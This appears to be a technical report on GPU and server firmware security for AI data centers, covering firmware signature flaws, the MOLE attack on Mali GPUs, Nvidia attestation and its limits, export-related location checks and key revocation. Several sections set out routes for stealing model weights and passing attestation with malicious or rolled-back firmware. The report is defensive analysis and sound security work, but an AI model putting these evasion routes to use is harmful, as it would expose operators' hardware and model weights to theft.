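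A contributor to oss-sec, a security mailing list, argued that any other fixed key would have failed just as the example key did, because the Google researchers seemed to have the key before they recognized it. That argument seems right, since every processor needs *k* to do the check, and a researcher who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others that share it. The contributor added that HMAC, a different keyed function, would have been as strong as the hash function inside it, even if its key were public.

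To exploit EntrySign, a flaw in AMD processors, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, according to TechSpot, which listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) adds Zen 5 to the list and warns that operating system updates can't fully fix the flaw. A complete fix requires new system firmware from the computer's manufacturer, so an operator with AMD processors in its AI servers must wait for both AMD and the server maker. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a conference talk about studying microcode with EntrySign, Kollenda was still using unpatched systems to load custom code.

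### MOLE and the Mali GPU

Arm's Mali GPUs are common in phones and small computers. Each contains a microcontroller that schedules work and runs firmware that the host's driver loads. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested what would happen if an attacker changed that firmware.

Researchers first modified a GPU's firmware to write a test value to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The write succeeded, which showed that the GPU hadn't verified the firmware. Next they wrote to memory inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep out even the operating system, and nothing blocked that write either. Finally, they made their code run whenever someone submitted a task to the GPU.

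In the attacked designs, the user's data stays encrypted while it passes through the untrusted driver. The system then decrypts the data in a protected area of memory so that the GPU can work on it. Hostile firmware can read the data once it is decrypted, because the protection treats the microcontroller it runs on as part of the GPU.

Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that the MOLE attack could copy protected data at more than 40 MB/s and change the results of AI models without visible signs. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel, but a trusted execution environment should protect against an attacker with that control.

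As a rough guide to what that speed means, a model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each takes up 1 TB:

*10¹² bytes ÷ (40 × 10⁶ bytes per second) = 25,000 seconds*

Copying the model would take about seven hours, or about 52 minutes if eight GPUs each held an eighth of it and leaked data at the same rate. The attacker would still have to get the data out of the data center.

These times don't predict the speed of an attack on a data-center GPU, which has different memory and host connections. More importantly, an attacker might not be able to start the attack on one. Lu and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs have a secure processor that verifies firmware, and that AMD doesn't allow modified firmware on its GPUs. They also place the H100 in a separate class of protected GPUs that isolate a whole virtual machine, while MOLE targeted smaller designs that protect only selected parts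 of the system. Hasan says the problem affects cloud accelerators too, but he doesn't test one.

Gu and colleagues observed Nvidia's GSP firmware copying data out of protected GPU memory, so an attacker who got past the signature check on an H100 might have the same kind of access that the MOLE attack gained on a Mali GPU.

### FAARM's proposed check

Hasan's defense, FAARM, would add the missing signature check. It runs in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which the operating system can't change. The monitor would verify the vendor's signature, confirm that the version is newer than the last one it accepted, copy the firmware into the microcontroller's memory, and lock that memory so that nobody can swap the firmware after the check.

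Hasan tested FAARM only in a software emulation on Google Colab. FAARM rejected tampered and outdated images in all 50 attempts of each kind, and verification and locking took 1.56 milliseconds on average. These results show that the logic can reject bad images, but not that real hardware would enforce the lock. Hasan acknowledges that the design needs tests on physical devices and that, without hardware write protection, it can't fully prevent tampering when the power goes off and on.

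The published procedure also seems to have a mistake. It accepts an image only if the image has a higher version number than the last one accepted, and then records the new number. A Mali GPU loads its firmware each time it initializes, so the monitor would accept an image the first time and reject it the next. Also accepting an equal version number would fix this.

Lu and colleagues see a harder problem in the size of the firmware-related code. It comes to about 60,000 lines, while the protected environments they attacked have about 5,000, so bringing all of it into the trusted computing base would make that base much larger. FAARM tries to avoid this by checking only the vendor's signature, but the operator then has to trust closed firmware from Arm. Lu and colleagues also found that some device makers put the firmware on GitHub, where an attacker could try to pass off a fake copy.

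### Has Nvidia had similar flaws?

The nearest Nvidia parallel to Supermicro's mistake is in the BMC of two older AI servers, the DGX-1 and DGX-2. According to Cybersecurity Help, the BMC didn't validate the 1,024-bit RSA public key it used to verify firmware signatures, which could let a local administrator run their own code. This looks like the same key-substitution danger that Hopper's FSP has to avoid.

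In November 2021, Nvidia disclosed a flaw in the GPU itself. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-23201 Detail* (2021), an internal microcontroller could let a privileged user "generate valid microcode by identifying, exploiting, and loading vulnerable microcode". Nvidia's description doesn't give the details, but the wording suggests that an attacker could load genuine Nvidia code with a bug in it, then use the bug to make the GPU accept other code.

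MITRE's *CVE-2021-23201* lists four affected GPU generations: Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing. NVIDIA stated that Ampere, the next data-center generation, was not affected. An attacker needed administrator or kernel rights and direct access to the GPU, which a customer has when renting a whole machine or a virtual machine with a GPU assigned only to it. Customers using a virtualized GPU weren't exposed unless someone had compromised the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines.

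A second flaw from that month, *CVE-2021-1088* (2021), might have let a privileged user read information through the microcontroller's debug functions, which weren't sufficiently restricted. The affected products included the DGX-1 and DGX-2.

Newer systems have had flaws in the controllers around the GPU. Nvidia's HGX boards, which hold the GPUs in many AI servers, have their own management controller. GCVE (2025) describes a flaw in Blackwell systems that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to that controller too. Heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports a flaw in the management controller of eight-GPU Hopper boards that also required BMC administrator access. An intruder who controlled the BMC could have used such a flaw to get closer to the GPUs, but the GPUs would still have checked their own firmware.

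In March 2026 Nvidia disclosed a flaw in a microcontroller for the ConnectX-8, the network device in its B300 systems. An attacker could change restricted settings and possibly tamper with data, according to GCVE (2026), which records no exploitation. NVD's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) classifies the flaw as an internal or debug mode that can override hardware locks, and its description doesn't mention signatures.

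Nvidia has kept patching this equipment. Vulners lists a September 2025 bulletin for the GPU BIOS in HGX and DGX systems, with a severity of 4.2 out of 10. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) covers updates from July 28, 2026. The August 2026 bulletins in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) don't include data-center GPU firmware.

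None of the flaws described in these notices would let an attacker run unsigned firmware on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. This is only modestly reassuring, because the firmware is closed and the public descriptions are often just a sentence or two. Customers can't tell from these descriptions whether anyone has tested the GPU's signature check as persistently as Binarly tested Supermicro's.

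## Would attestation reveal a harmful update signed by the vendor?

Customers can't inspect the signature check inside an H100, but they can request a signed report of the firmware the GPU is running, a process called attestation. Because the customer compares this report with values that Nvidia publishes, attestation can expose firmware that Nvidia never released, but not a harmful update that Nvidia did release.

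### The steps of a GPU attestation

The software that checks the report is the verifier. It can run in the customer's own virtual machine or as a remote service. A check has five steps:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, or nonce, and the driver passes it to the GPU. The GPU must include the nonce in its report, so a dishonest host can't send an old report from before an attack.
2. The GPU returns the report, signed with its attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe 64 records in an H100's report, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware in the graphics card's flash memory.
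3. The verifier checks the chain of five certificates behind that signature. A key that Nvidia fused into the GPU at the factory certifies the attestation key, and the chain continues up to Nvidia's root certificate. The driver supplies the root, so the verifier swaps in its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
4. The verifier asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of these certificates.
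5. The verifier downloads the reference values for the driver and VBIOS versions in the report. These come in signed files that Nvidia calls reference integrity manifests (RIMs). The verifier checks the signatures on the files and compares their values with the GPU's measurements.

The verifier that Gu and colleagues traced finishes steps 3 and 4 before it requests the report, but the order does not affect the result.

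The GPU passes only if each measurement in the report that the manifests cover matches one of the values they allow for it. An altered image has a different hash, so its measurement should not match.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also reports separately whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debug facilities are enabled. A customer should check both, since a GPU with the right firmware could still expose data in debug mode.

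A passing GPU report doesn't cover the whole server. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver and was surprised that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the driver itself. To check the driver, a customer needs a separate report from the host's processor on the contents of the virtual machine.

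Other devices need their own attestation reports. On the switch tray of Nvidia's GB200 systems, these come from the external roots of trust (eRoTs). Each component that an eRoT protects has two flash chips, and according to Nvidia the eRoT measures both, so a harmful image stored on the spare chip should also appear in the report. The BMC collects the reports but can't forge the eRoTs' signatures. However, one of the commands for requesting a report makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the verifier doesn't supply it. A hostile BMC could presumably then replay an old report.

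### Nvidia's role in every check

NVIDIA runs all three services that support these checks. The RIM Service supplies the reference values, and the OCSP Service (named after the Online Certificate Status Protocol) reports whether a certificate has been revoked. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) can do the whole comparison for the customer. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who are Intel and NVIDIA employees, explain that NRAS receives the GPU's report, queries the other two services and returns a signed token with the result.

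Nvidia also signs the firmware and certifies the GPU's identity. The table shows what someone could do by misusing each of these powers. The right-hand column is inferred from how the checks work, not from reported attacks.

| Nvidia's power | Possible misuse |
|---|---|
| Signing firmware | Make GPUs accept harmful code |
| Certifying devices | Certify a key that belongs to no real GPU, then use it to sign false reports |
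| Answering revocation queries | Keep vouching for a GPU whose key has leaked |
| Publishing reference values | List a harmful image's measurement as genuine |
| Running NRAS | Issue a passing result whatever the report contains |

A customer can avoid NRAS by using another verifier, but this removes only the last power listed in the table. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, offers a local verifier that doesn't send the GPU's report to NRAS. According to Intel, this verifier still depends on Nvidia for the reference values and the certificate status.

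Nvidia runs NRAS in a secure enclave, a protected environment that should stop outsiders from altering the results. Nvidia still controls the service, so the enclave does little to protect a customer who worries about Nvidia itself.

Nvidia may use separate private keys to sign firmware and reference values. Gu and colleagues found one certificate chain for devices and another for manifests, so someone who stole the firmware key wouldn't automatically be able to sign false reference values. But Nvidia holds all the keys, so it could still sign both a harmful update and reference values that match it.

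Customers can also weaken the checks by accident. In Nvidia's *API Documentation*, a sample command for querying a certificate turns off the nonce and the verification of the response. The command may be meant only as a quick test, and Nvidia's own verification software reports on both. But a verifier built around the sample command could accept a forged or outdated response.

### Altered firmware without a valid signature

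If the signature check works, the GPU won't run altered firmware. The operator would see that the GPU doesn't start, without needing attestation.

Attestation is useful if a bug in the signature check, like the one in Supermicro's BMCs, lets an altered image run. The image's hash wouldn't match any reference value, so the verifier would reject the GPU. This assumes that the code taking the measurements is intact and that the attacker can't use the same bug to change the measurements.

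### Firmware signed with a stolen key

A thief with Nvidia's firmware signing key can sign a harmful image *m′*, and the GPU will run it. The GPU then reports the image's hash, *H(m′)*, which doesn't match any value Nvidia has published. Attestation is most valuable in this case because the signature check accepts the harmful image.

Attestation protects the customer from the thief's update only if the customer runs the check and refuses to use a GPU that fails it. Many operators may not request reports, especially if they don't use confidential computing. The harmful code must also be in a component that the GPU measures, and the thief must not be able to sign manifests or interfere with NRAS.

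The thief might do better to load an older Nvidia release with a known vulnerability than to load new code. The old release has a genuine signature and genuine reference values, so it can pass attestation unless Nvidia has suspended those values. The thief could then exploit the vulnerability after the GPU has measured the firmware. The attestation report would correctly identify the version that loaded but would not show what the thief did to it afterward.

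### Harmful firmware that Nvidia releases normally

If Nvidia releases harmful firmware in the usual way, the firmware passes every check. The GPU runs the image because Nvidia signed it. The GPU measures the image accurately, and the measurement matches the reference value because Nvidia took that value from the same image. The verifier correctly reports success, since the GPU is running exactly what Nvidia released.

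Better hardware wouldn't help, since nothing in the process has malfunctioned. Someone would have to examine the firmware or notice it misbehaving.

Nvidia would find it harder to hide a firmware image made for one customer. That image would have its own hash, so Nvidia would have to add the hash to a manifest or have NRAS return a false pass. A customer who ran a local verifier and compared manifests with other customers might notice the unusual hash.

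But Nvidia could avoid this by sending everyone the same image, so that all customers would see the same hash. Attestation results include an identifier for each GPU, and firmware could presumably read such an identifier and run the harmful code only on the targeted GPUs. The drawback for Nvidia is that every customer would have a copy of the harmful code, and any researcher might find it.

### When the harmful code runs first

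Attestation works only if trustworthy code measures each piece of firmware before it runs. A thief with the right key might replace the measuring code.

The H100 has some protection against this. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU mixes a secret from its fuses with measurements of specific firmware to produce the attestation key. In simplified form:

*k = F(s, H(c))*

Here *s* is the secret, *c* is the early firmware, and *F* is a function that is impractical to invert. If a thief replaces *c* with *c′*, the GPU produces a different key, *k′*. The harmful code has no access to *s*, so it can't compute the old key.

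The certificate for the attestation key also contains a firmware identifier. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains this more clearly for the BlueField-3 network card. One of the card's certificates holds a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can be changed, and another holds a hash of the main firmware.

On the GPU, the harmful code *c′* could use *k′* to sign a report with genuine-looking measurements while running something else. The only sign of this would be the identifier in the certificate, which should reflect *c′*. *GPU Claims* lists a check that this identifier matches the one in the report. That isn't enough, because the harmful code writes the report and can copy the certificate's identifier into it. The verifier also has to compare the certificate's identifier with a trusted value. The list doesn't mention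 this comparison, but Nvidia's software may make it anyway.

If the harmful code could use the fused key that certifies the attestation key, it could issue itself a certificate with a false identifier, and no remote check would detect it. Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2, the GPU's security engine, can use this key. But Nvidia's patents and a talk by its engineers conflict on whether SEC2 or the FSP performs attestation, and the researchers couldn't settle the question from outside. This attack is an inference from the design, and it would be hard to carry out because the thief would need the key for the earliest firmware and a way to install that firmware.

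### What a record of versions is good for

Defenders of attestation can reply that it at least establishes which version ran. An operator can then pin the firmware by accepting only the measurements of a version it has chosen. A new Nvidia release then fails the check until the operator approves it, even if Nvidia has published reference values for it. Yeluri and colleagues say that Intel's Trust Authority lets customers write their own detailed rules for judging GPUs. An operator could also withhold the keys that decrypt the weights until the GPU meets those rules.

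Saved attestation reports are also useful after a harmful update is discovered. Suppose Nvidia releases firmware in January and researchers find a backdoor in it in June. An operator who saved every report could list the GPUs that ran that firmware and work out which models were on them. Ordinary server logs might contain the same information, but an intruder could have edited them, whereas changing an old report would break its signature. The operator should save the certificates and nonces along with the reports.

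The reference values are easy to collect. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a wiki page explaining how to query Nvidia's public RIM service. The service lists identifiers for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, ConnectX-7 firmware and switch firmware. Anyone could download the list every day and look for entries that have changed or that appeared without an announcement.

This is a good argument for keeping records, but it doesn't make harmful firmware safe to run. A hash can't show what the code does, and Nvidia's firmware is closed-source. The forum user with the modified driver also asked whether there was a way to reproduce the measurements without a GPU, but the reply didn't say. Without such a method, an operator can't be sure that a firmware file it has studied produced a given measurement.

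Pinning a firmware version protects an operator only if that version is clean, and it delays security fixes. In the example above, an attacker could have copied the weights in January, five months before anyone had reason to check.

### Why a vendor might sign harmful firmware

A vendor can unknowingly sign a harmful update if an employee adds a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake and reviewers miss it. Attestation gives the same result whether the flaw is deliberate or accidental.

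Intruders who reached the vendor's build server, as they did at Adobe, could alter the next release. If the vendor then calculated its reference values from the altered image, it would be vouching for the attackers' code.

The vendor may also have a commercial reason, as Nvidia did when it limited cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards. Nvidia announced that limit, but a vendor could use the same power less openly to slow down older chips or restrict features to customers who pay for a license. Owners might consider such an update harmful even if the vendor thought it was legitimate.

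Lastly, a government could order a company to sign a harmful update. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares Nvidia's position on backdoors to the one Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, took in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple's help to get into an iPhone.

### Apple and the FBI

The phone had belonged to the employer of one of the attackers in the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had the phone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help.

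Apple was to provide software that would turn off the automatic erasure, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The order proposed that Apple tie the software to that phone's unique identifier so that it wouldn't run on any other. The FBI could have hired its own programmers to write such software and could already install it, but the iPhone would run it only with Apple's signature.

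The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. It argued that the request was limited to one phone and that Apple could keep the software in its possession. Apple replied that the Act didn't give courts this power, that forcing it to write and sign code violated its right to free speech, and that other agencies would soon ask for the same thing.

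No court resolved the dispute. The day before a hearing in March 2016, the government said an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it said it had the data and no longer needed Apple, and the judge withdrew the order. In a separate drug case in New York, another magistrate judge had refused a similar request in February. The government appealed but dropped that request too after someone supplied the passcode.

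The dispute ended without settling whether an American court can force a company to sign weakened software. It is still the clearest evidence that a government might try, and that the company's signature can be the only thing the government lacks.

A GPU maker could face a harder version of the Apple case. The FBI already held the phone it wanted to open, and the owner had agreed to the search. To take weights from a running AI server, a government would also need someone to install the firmware. It might get help from the data center, or wait for the operator to install a normal release. Apple could also object in public, whereas an order to a GPU maker might require secrecy. Customers might then never hear about the order, and attestation would report the resulting firmware as genuine.

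### China's questions about the H20

In the summer of 2025, China accused Nvidia of having already built such controls into the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. After the United States lifted its restrictions on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had backdoors, according to PC Gamer. The agency said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency asked Nvidia for documents.

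In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber denied that the company's chips contain any of the three. He argued that criminals and hostile governments could exploit any secret control. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access. The NSA introduced it in 1993, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber also opposed proposals to require kill switches in GPUs, so his post responded to politicians in Washington as well as to Beijing.

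Neither side has offered much technical evidence. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a backdoor in the H20, and Reber's post doesn't include test results or an outside audit. Attestation couldn't settle the matter, because a passing result would show a Chinese company that its H20 was running Nvidia's own firmware, which is what the regulator said it distrusted.

A denial about existing chips also doesn't cover future updates. Nvidia could be telling the truth about the H20 and still be able to sign firmware that shuts it down. The owner would still have to install that firmware, and a Chinese owner might be reluctant to.

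### US proposals for checking where chips are

The American debate is mainly about smuggling. In May 2025, lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips had been diverted to places such as China. The first version also allowed for later measures, including remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks.

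Congress has since made the bill more flexible. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that doesn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) allows a mechanism based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism for exported chips. Periodic inspections are one option, but Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that smugglers could hide chips before an inspection if they knew its date.

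The bill is close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November, the Trump administration had discussed the bill and two related ones with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them.

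The industry has given mixed signals about whether location checks would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

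### How a location check works

One method has already worked in a demonstration on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which answers with a signed proof of its identity. The server measures how long the answer takes. If the signal travels at speed *v* and the answer arrives after time *t*, the chip's distance *d* has an upper limit:

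*d ≤ v × t / 2*

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds of sending a query, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km away, so a chip there would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer.

A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, since the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The method also locates the key that signs the answer rather than the chip itself, so a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it on a computer in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. And since Nvidia certifies the keys, a government that relied on this check would be trusting Nvidia much as a customer who relies on attestation does.

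### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia now has its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Operators install a small program on their servers that sends data about each GPU to Nvidia's cloud service. An early preview was opt-in, and Nvidia stressed that it could only read data, according to Converge Digest. TechSpot reported that Nvidia also said the software can't disable a GPU or change how it behaves.

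On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). These companies must use it to show US export officials which GPUs they have and where. Nvidia says the system already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and the company will also carry out physical inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

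Reber's post defended software features as optional and under the user's control, but the new rule takes that choice away from foreign neoclouds. However, the rule isn't a kill switch, and it doesn't contradict his claim that the chips have no hidden controls.

The system estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the system uses attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, a dishonest operator could perhaps alter the data before it reaches Nvidia.

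The program on the server is open source, so outsiders can check Nvidia's assurance that it only reads data. The House committee's text would allow a location check inside closed GPU firmware, where outsiders couldn't verify such an assurance. Nvidia would sign that firmware and publish its reference values, so attestation would confirm that the check was running but not what else the firmware did.

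## Can a stolen key or a bad firmware version be revoked?

Devices already in use keep accepting firmware signed with a stolen key, or a release with a dangerous flaw, even after the vendor learns of the problem. The vendor can quickly revoke a certificate on its own server, but that affects only software that queries the server. To make the devices themselves reject a key or a version, someone has to update every machine, and some chips may have no way to stop trusting a key.

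### Expiry, revocation, replacement and blocking

People often use "revoke" for four different actions.

| Action | Who must act | Location of the new rule | Effect on a device that is offline or never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a certificate expire | Nobody, since the issuer chose the date in advance | The certificate itself | The device already has the date, but may ignore it or lack a reliable clock |
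| Revoking a certificate | The issuer | A status server or a list of blocked certificates | None |
| Replacing the signing key | The vendor, then whoever installs the update | The device's firmware or fuses | None; it still accepts the old key |
| Blocking an old version | The vendor, then whoever installs the update | The device's firmware, fuses or other one-time memory | None; it still accepts the old version |

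Expiry is the weakest of these. A key hash in a chip's fuses has no expiry date, and software may still accept an expired certificate, as Windows did with Nvidia's stolen ones.

Blocking old versions doesn't stop a thief who has the signing key. A device with anti-rollback accepts an image only if the signature is valid and the version number is at least some minimum. But the version number is part of the signed image, so the thief can choose it. If the minimum is 12, the thief can label a malicious image 13 and sign it.

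Once a device has replaced a stolen key, it rejects any firmware the thief signs with it. It also rejects every flawed release the vendor signed with the old key, a benefit Supermicro gave up by keeping its key after the BMC flaws. But good releases signed with the old key stop working too, so a device that checks signatures at startup must have firmware signed with the new key before it drops the old one, or it won't start.

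### Limits set by the hardware

Nobody can patch a boot ROM, so if the FSP's boot ROM had a bug in its signature check, Nvidia could fix it only in chips it hadn't made yet.

Fuses are slightly more flexible, since an update can burn a 0 to a 1. But a chip can't switch to a different key hash, because some of the 1s would need to become 0s. A designer can prepare for a theft by including several hashes, each with an extra fuse that disables it. With *s* hashes, the vendor can retire *s − 1* keys and still have one that works. This helps only if the vendor keeps the spare private keys somewhere the same thief can't reach.

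Version counters also run out. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes the counters in the company's DRIVE chips for cars, which can start only firmware whose version number is at least the value stored in fuses. That minimum is the sum of two parts. NVIDIA sets one part at the factory as an ordinary binary number, so *N* fuses can hold any value up to *2^N − 1*. The other part can be raised in steps after the sale. It can't use ordinary binary, because going from 01 to 10 would mean resetting a blown fuse, which is impossible. It uses one fuse per step instead, so *N* fuses allow only *N* increases.

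One small security processor on these chips records the minimum firmware version it accepts in three factory fuses, which encode a value up to 7, and 16 field fuses, which each add one. The minimum therefore cannot exceed 23. If the vendor raised it every month after the sale, the field fuses would run out in 16 months, so vendors have good reason to save these increases for serious flaws.

An update may not raise the counter immediately. DRIVE chips burn fuses only when the supply voltages and temperature are suitable, and otherwise try again at the next start. The device maker must also have opted in by burning another fuse. A machine can therefore run the new firmware while still accepting the old one.

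### Revocation on Nvidia's GPUs

Some Ampere GPUs also have version fuses. Courbot's Linux driver code, in *ga102.rs*, provides for 16 firmware version registers on each of three engines, including the GSP and SEC2. According to Courbot's *fwsec.rs*, an image of FWSEC, the security program in the graphics card's ROM, can carry several signatures, one for each fuse version it supports. When loading FWSEC, the driver reads the GPU's fuse version and stops with an error if no signature matches it. If the fuse version is 3, an old image with signatures only for versions 1 and 2 won't load.

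An intruder who controls the host could remove that check from the driver, so the protection depends on the GPU checking too. The GPU probably does, since its boot ROM receives the same numbers the driver used to find the right register.

Much less is public about newer GPUs. Linux kernel documentation on Hopper and Blackwell describes how the FSP checks a signature, but doesn't describe a version counter or a way to retire a key. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which covers confidential computing, offers one hint. It says that for customers who use Secure AI, rollback from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This may mean that the GPUs refuse the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA won't help anyone who installs it.

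The July 2026 update for the DGX H100 includes GPU tray package 1.9.0. If its numbering matches the HGX releases, operators who have kept up with updates have installed firmware that prevents them from going back to some older versions.

### ConnectX, BlueField and the external roots of trust

ConnectX cards get their rules about which firmware versions to accept from the firmware image. The image can list up to 32 forbidden versions and has a separate field for the lowest version allowed. In an example from NVIDIA, the list forbids one version and the minimum is zero, so the card would still accept every other version. NVIDIA's manual for a related tool, *mstflint*, also includes the command for setting the list.

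An intruder may be able to get around a list like this by installing an intermediate version first. Suppose version 10 forbids version 5 but still allows version 8, which came out before anyone knew about the flaw in 5. The intruder could install version 8, whose own list doesn't mention version 5, and then install version 5. Setting the minimum to 10 would prevent this, and so would having the card always keep the newest list it has received. The card could identify the newest list by its creation date, but NVIDIA's instructions don't explain how the card uses that date.

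Nvidia could probably revoke a stolen ConnectX key with a single firmware release. Nvidia would sign the release with the stolen key, so that existing cards accept it, but replace that key with a new one in the release's list of accepted keys. A card running this release would reject anything the thief signed. A card that missed the release would reject later ones signed only with the new key, so Nvidia would have to keep the transitional release available.

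This procedure is inferred from how the key list works. Images with two signatures let a vendor change keys gradually, but after a theft a long overlap helps the thief, who can use the old key on every card that still accepts it.

An NVIDIA change log lists anti-rollback protection in version 4.17.0 of its network card tools, meant to keep people from installing old, vulnerable firmware. The entry doesn't show whether the card enforces this protection or only the tool does. If only the tool does, an intruder could bypass it by using an older version of the tool.

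Nvidia is less able to change the key used in BlueField's first check. It describes one key hash in the card's fuses and mentions neither a spare nor a way to disable that hash. If the chip has no spare and a thief had the matching private key, Nvidia could remove the danger completely only by replacing the cards.

The best evidence that NVIDIA uses hardware revocation comes from the switch trays of its GB200 systems. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists anti-rollback fuses and key revocation fuses, with separate sets for the eRoT's own firmware and for the component it protects. The eRoT puts a hash of each set in its attestation report, and NVIDIA publishes the expected values. An operator could use these reports to find devices that missed a revocation. NVIDIA doesn't state how many keys or versions the fuses can retire.

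The eRoT on H100 boards may support key revocation and rollback protection, since it seems to use Microchip's CEC1736 chip. Microchip's *CEC173X-TFLX Real Time Platform Root of Trust Controller* (2024), the data sheet for a version of that chip family, lists both features. Nvidia may have set up its own chips differently.

### What a certificate hold does

Nvidia can also warn customers about a firmware version without changing anything on the GPU, by revoking the certificate for that version's reference values. According to Nvidia's *Releases*, its certificate status service has covered the H100's device certificates and its driver and VBIOS reference values since July 2023. Nvidia added its NVSwitch chips in August 2024.

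One form of revocation is a "certificate hold", which is a suspension. Under the general standard for these certificates, the issuer can lift a hold, but other revocations are permanent. NVIDIA's verifier adds a warning to the attestation result if a certificate is on hold. However, the Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that if the reference values for a driver or VBIOS are revoked, that version is no longer usable and the customer must switch to another.

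A hold therefore works like a list of suspect versions on Nvidia's server. The GPU keeps running the firmware and will load it again at the next start. Customers benefit only if their verifier queries the server and their own rules don't treat the warning as a pass.

A site without an internet connection can't query the server. NVIDIA offers such sites Trust Outpost (*Customer-Managed Attestation*), which keeps local copies of the reference values and certificate statuses and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. These copies can be out of date. If an operator refreshed them every Monday and NVIDIA put a version on hold on Tuesday, the site could keep approving that version for six days.

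Problems with the GPU's own certificate are harder to fix than expired reference values, for which the customer only has to install a newer version. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate, the Python guide recommends that the customer stop using the device and get a replacement. The general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives similar advice for an expired device certificate. A working GPU could therefore become useless for confidential computing on a date that NVIDIA set when it issued the certificate.

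### Replacing Microsoft's 2011 certificates

In 2026, server makers had to carry out a large, planned key replacement because Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates were expiring. Old cards kept working, but hosts can't accept code signed only under Microsoft's 2023 certificates unless they have those certificates.

On a DGX H100, the change takes several steps:

1. Nvidia uses its Platform Key to sign Microsoft's 2023 Key Enrollment Key (KEK).
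2. The operator installs the new KEK with a system firmware update. NVIDIA released this update in July 2026.
3. Someone adds Microsoft's 2023 certificates to the allowed list. Microsoft can authorize this with the new KEK, or the server maker can include the certificates in a firmware update.
4. The operator installs network card firmware with an option ROM signed under the 2023 certificate.

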